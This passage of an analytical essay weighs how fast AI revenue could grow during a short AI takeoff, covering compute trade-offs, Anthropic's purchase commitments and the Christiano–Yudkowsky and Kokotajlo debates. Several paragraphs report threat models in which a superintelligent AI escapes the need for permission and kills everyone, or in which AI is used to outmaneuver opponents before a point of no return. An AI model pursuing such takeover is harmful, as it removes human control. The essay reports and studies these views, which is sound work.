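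These routes could plausibly add tens of billions of dollars within months, and a large government contract could add more. None of them would bring in trillions that quickly.

### How much compute is left for customers

Every chip that serves a customer is unavailable for research. Amodei illustrates this trade-off with a hypothetical company that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. The company has to order the compute before it knows how much customers will want. If they want more than it expected, serving them takes compute away from research and profits rise. If they want less, the company loses money and has more compute left for research.

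In this example, using every chip to serve customers would double revenue to $300 billion and stop the research. Anthropic could expand service further than that, because it spent about four times as much on research computing as on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If all of that research capacity could serve customers just as well, Anthropic could handle five times the usage. But a company in the middle of a takeoff would have little reason to give up the research that produced its lead.

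Better software eases the compute shortage over time. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much work, so after five doublings the half of the chips reserved for customers could do 32 times as much. The shortage would therefore be worst at the start of a takeoff and for the most expensive new models. Later, the available compute could probably do far more work than firms were ready to hand over to AI.

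Amodei's example also implies that if customers adopt AI more slowly than the company planned for, the company has more chips left for research. Slow adoption would cost it money, but could slightly speed up the takeoff over a few months.

### Amodei's estimate of the revenue lag

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he was more confident about when very capable AI would arrive than about when the revenue would follow. He had a hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one or two years away. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after that, or possibly as many as five, though he doubted it would take that long.

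In the scenario he considers the slow end of the plausible range, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when the industry earns in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later. If that means going from $200 billion to $2 trillion, revenue would grow 3.2-fold a year, which corresponds to a T of almost four years. The two leading companies' revenue has grown at about that rate since August.

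Even his more optimistic numbers leave a gap in a short takeoff. He thinks very capable AI might be compelling enough for revenue to grow three- to tenfold a year, even from a base of hundreds of billions of dollars. Over six months, that growth would multiply revenue by 1.7 to 3.2, raising it from the current $130 billion to between $225 billion and $410 billion.

Amodei sells AI, so he has a reason to predict large revenues, but his guess for 2026 was too low. He guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat after three years of roughly tenfold increases. By the end of October, its revenue run-rate had already risen ninefold since December.

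### Why buying compute a year too early could be fatal

Patel asked why Anthropic doesn't buy far more compute if Amodei believes his own forecast. Amodei answered that a company has to commit to data centers one or two years before it can use them. At the start of 2026, Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $10 billion. If it assumed tenfold growth every year, it would expect $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract.

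Amodei said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue then came to only $800 billion. Revenue would fall that short if it grew about ninefold a year instead of tenfold. If it grew fivefold a year, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the yearly bill. If the expected growth came a year late, revenue at that point would be $100 billion. Anthropic therefore buys enough compute to support hundreds of billions in revenue, and accepts that it may have to turn customers away if demand is higher.

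Patel replied that he would happily pay $5 trillion to run a real country of geniuses, because they could work on AI research or start businesses of their own. He added that the difference would matter if a competitor bought $1 trillion of compute a year and Anthropic bought $300 billion. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain but thought it was too small to justify the risk of being wrong by a year. He also pointed out that nobody could supply that much compute yet. By his rough figures, the industry is adding 10–15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling that amount each year. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt, it would be spending $3 trillion or more a year by about 2029.

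Events since February support his caution so far, despite Anthropic's fast growth. If its revenue run-rate kept growing at October's pace, it would reach about $500 billion at the end of 2027. Anthropic would then have more revenue than almost any other company in the world, but it still couldn't pay for $1 trillion of compute.

Anthropic has nevertheless taken on $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. Roughly half is due by the end of 2030, and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is less than the October run-rate but leaves little for staff and other costs. The commitments then average $117 billion a year through 2030, so Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay for them out of revenue. Some of the contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't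 use. Kahn contrasts these fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time.

The risk depends on how long the lag lasts. A company could survive a six-month delay by borrowing or selling shares. A two-year delay could ruin even the company with the best AI if it had bought compute expecting customers to come at once.

### Would the economy speed up first?

AI safety researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether a takeoff would be visible in the economy before it was over. Paul Christiano expects what he calls a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so it would be easy to notice.

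Christiano reasons that somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology earlier, and that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would still be worth a great deal. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published a long exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on AI risk, goes through Christiano's 2018 essay point by point. One of Christiano's arguments concerns the period of a short takeoff. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a less powerful AI that could still transform the world, and enjoyed six months of "absurd profits".

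Yudkowsky answers that a near-complete version of an invention often has almost none of the finished version's effect. He knows of no company that had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and reached 10% of its value. He also thinks most of the delay in using AI comes from slow adoption, regulation and bureaucracy, which better technology wouldn't remove. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, for example, so designing one in an hour would barely bring it to patients sooner. Governments could raise output a great deal by allowing more housing and immigration, but they choose not to. He expects them to forbid AI from building houses as well. Perfect machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because few of them are about language.

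Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on its usual path until a superintelligent AI no longer needs anyone's permission, at which point he thinks it would kill everyone. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he seriously suggests this could happen before the average person can buy a self-driving car, which governments have to approve.

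Christiano allows for deployment lags. He argues that current AI is slow to deploy and that very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so there should be a period in between when deployment takes an intermediate time. In terms of the S-curve, T would shrink gradually as AI improved. Yudkowsky objects that the laws and habits that determine T needn't change gradually with the technology.

The evidence of 2026 supports Christiano and Yudkowsky on different points. Christiano was right that AI well short of superintelligence could earn a lot of money, but Yudkowsky had allowed for this in lightly regulated niches, and programming is one. World output shows no sign of the acceleration Christiano expects. If customers pay 20% of the value of the work, the two companies' $130 billion buys about $650 billion of work a year, or about 0.6% of world output. With a T of two years, that could rise to about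 2% in six months. A short takeoff that began now would therefore end long before world output could complete a four-year doubling. Christiano could reply that this is a reason to doubt that a short takeoff is about to begin.

Slow adoption also weakens the argument about absurd profits. In the table above, six months of growth brings the two leading companies at most $17 billion of extra revenue if T is five years, and at most $53 billion if T is two. For profits to be absurd within six months, firms would have to adopt the new AI several times faster than they do now, or its owner would have to make money without them. Investors might still fund the earlier AI for what it would earn later.

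### Kokotajlo's case against measuring takeoff by GDP

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Some AI abilities would bring that point closer and others would speed up the economy, each after its own delay, so there is no particular reason for the point of no return and faster growth to happen together.

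Kokotajlo gives several ways the point of no return could come first. Putting new products into use around the world might take years, while an AI that only had to outmaneuver political opponents might need much less time. Rival powers might also keep their best AI off the market, so it wouldn't affect output. As a partial precedent, European empires controlled most of the Americas and the world's oceans by 1700, but world growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and says only that the point of no return could well come first.

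In one of his scenarios, everybody can see AI progress and profitable applications, but a deployment lag of several years keeps growth at 3%. Growth then jumps to 300% without stopping at 30%. In another, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, which is too expensive to replace many workers but affordable for anyone who wants to use it to gain power.

Later writers have made similar points. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests a new term for a world with very strong AI tools that governments keep out of housing and medicine. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates the takeoff of AI's capabilities from that of its impact, and notes that either could be faster. Regulation might hold back the impact of very capable AI for decades, but impact could catch up quickly if more advanced AI is easier to adopt. Davidson thinks impact is probably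 more important and harder to predict.

His own model leaves out the delay between developing AI and using it. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he estimates about three years from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Firms could therefore still need up to a year of hard work to hand over a task that AI could readily automate, and a six-month takeoff would end before those that needed the full year had finished.

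AI companies' revenue is a better signal than GDP, since it rose more than fourfold in ten months while the change barely showed up in world output. Kokotajlo has since helped write forecasts that use revenue to gauge capability. But his argument about GDP also applies to revenue, because a company that kept its best model to itself could go through most of a takeoff with ordinary sales figures.

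### Does a takeoff need revenue?

Over several years, revenue helps drive AI progress. Amodei explains that an AI company can't spend all its compute on training, because without revenue it couldn't raise money or buy next year's compute. You and Bye describe the resulting loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that buys the compute to improve AI further.

The loop is slow because data centers take a year or two to build. An AI company that earns revenue in the third month of a six-month takeoff can't turn it into new chips before the sixth. It could rent existing chips, and with enough cash it might outbid other users for them, which would help it overtake a rival. But a software intelligence explosion doesn't require additional chips.

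In a takeoff that lasts months, the money a leading company has already raised from investors matters more than any revenue customers could add. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The remaining money would pay its computing commitments for the next twelve months almost twice over, even if every customer left. It is also about two and a half times the $53 billion that the two leading companies together could gain from six months of growth with a T of two years.

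Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. If the managers believe that, they have a strong reason to keep using chips for research even when customers would pay for them. They might also keep the newest model inside the company, either to stop rivals from learning from it or because it wasn't safe to release.

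*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, models takeoff using compute, coding ability and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). It leaves out revenue, except as a separate rough check on when human-level AI will arrive. At the time, AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, a trend that would take it to $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this trend some weight but note that such trends often change and that nobody knows what level of revenue would signal human-level AI.

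Revenue could still matter indirectly. Investors who saw flat sales for a year might refuse to pay for the next data center, and a company with large fixed bills would then have to cut research. If the company was willing to reveal its new models' abilities, it could show investors those instead of sales growth.

### Takeoffs of four months, one year and several years

These are the limits on the two companies' combined run-rate, starting from $130 billion:

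| Length of takeoff | T = 5 years | T = 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | $174 billion (1.3×) | $270 billion (2.1×) |
| One year | $313 billion (2.4×) | $1.2 trillion (9×) |
| Three years | $1.8 trillion (14×) | No useful limit |

In a four-month takeoff, the extra money received would be only about $7–21 billion, less than Anthropic alone owes for compute in a typical four months. Slow adoption would keep most of the new AI's value out of the company's accounts but would hardly affect the takeoff. Sales would look like those of a good quarter. The company could end up with vastly better AI than it sold, while most firms were still deciding how to use the previous version.

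The answer is less clear for a one-year takeoff. The extra revenue could be $80 billion to $340 billion, and the upper end would be enough to decide which company could rent the most compute. Data centers ordered at the start might open near the end. Firms that had prepared could finish a first round of changes, while those that began late would still be buying last year's AI. Misjudging demand would hurt a company with Anthropic's reserves but probably wouldn't bankrupt it, unless it had ordered compute on the scale Amodei describes.

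If the takeoff lasts three years or more, adoption has time to catch up, and trillions in revenue become possible even with a T of five years. Revenue would then affect who leads, because it would pay for several generations of chips. Buying chips too early is also most dangerous in this case, since a company could be right about the technology and still run out of money waiting for customers. In late 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures model, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so within three. Those odds imply a 70% chance that companies would have at least a year to sell what they had built.
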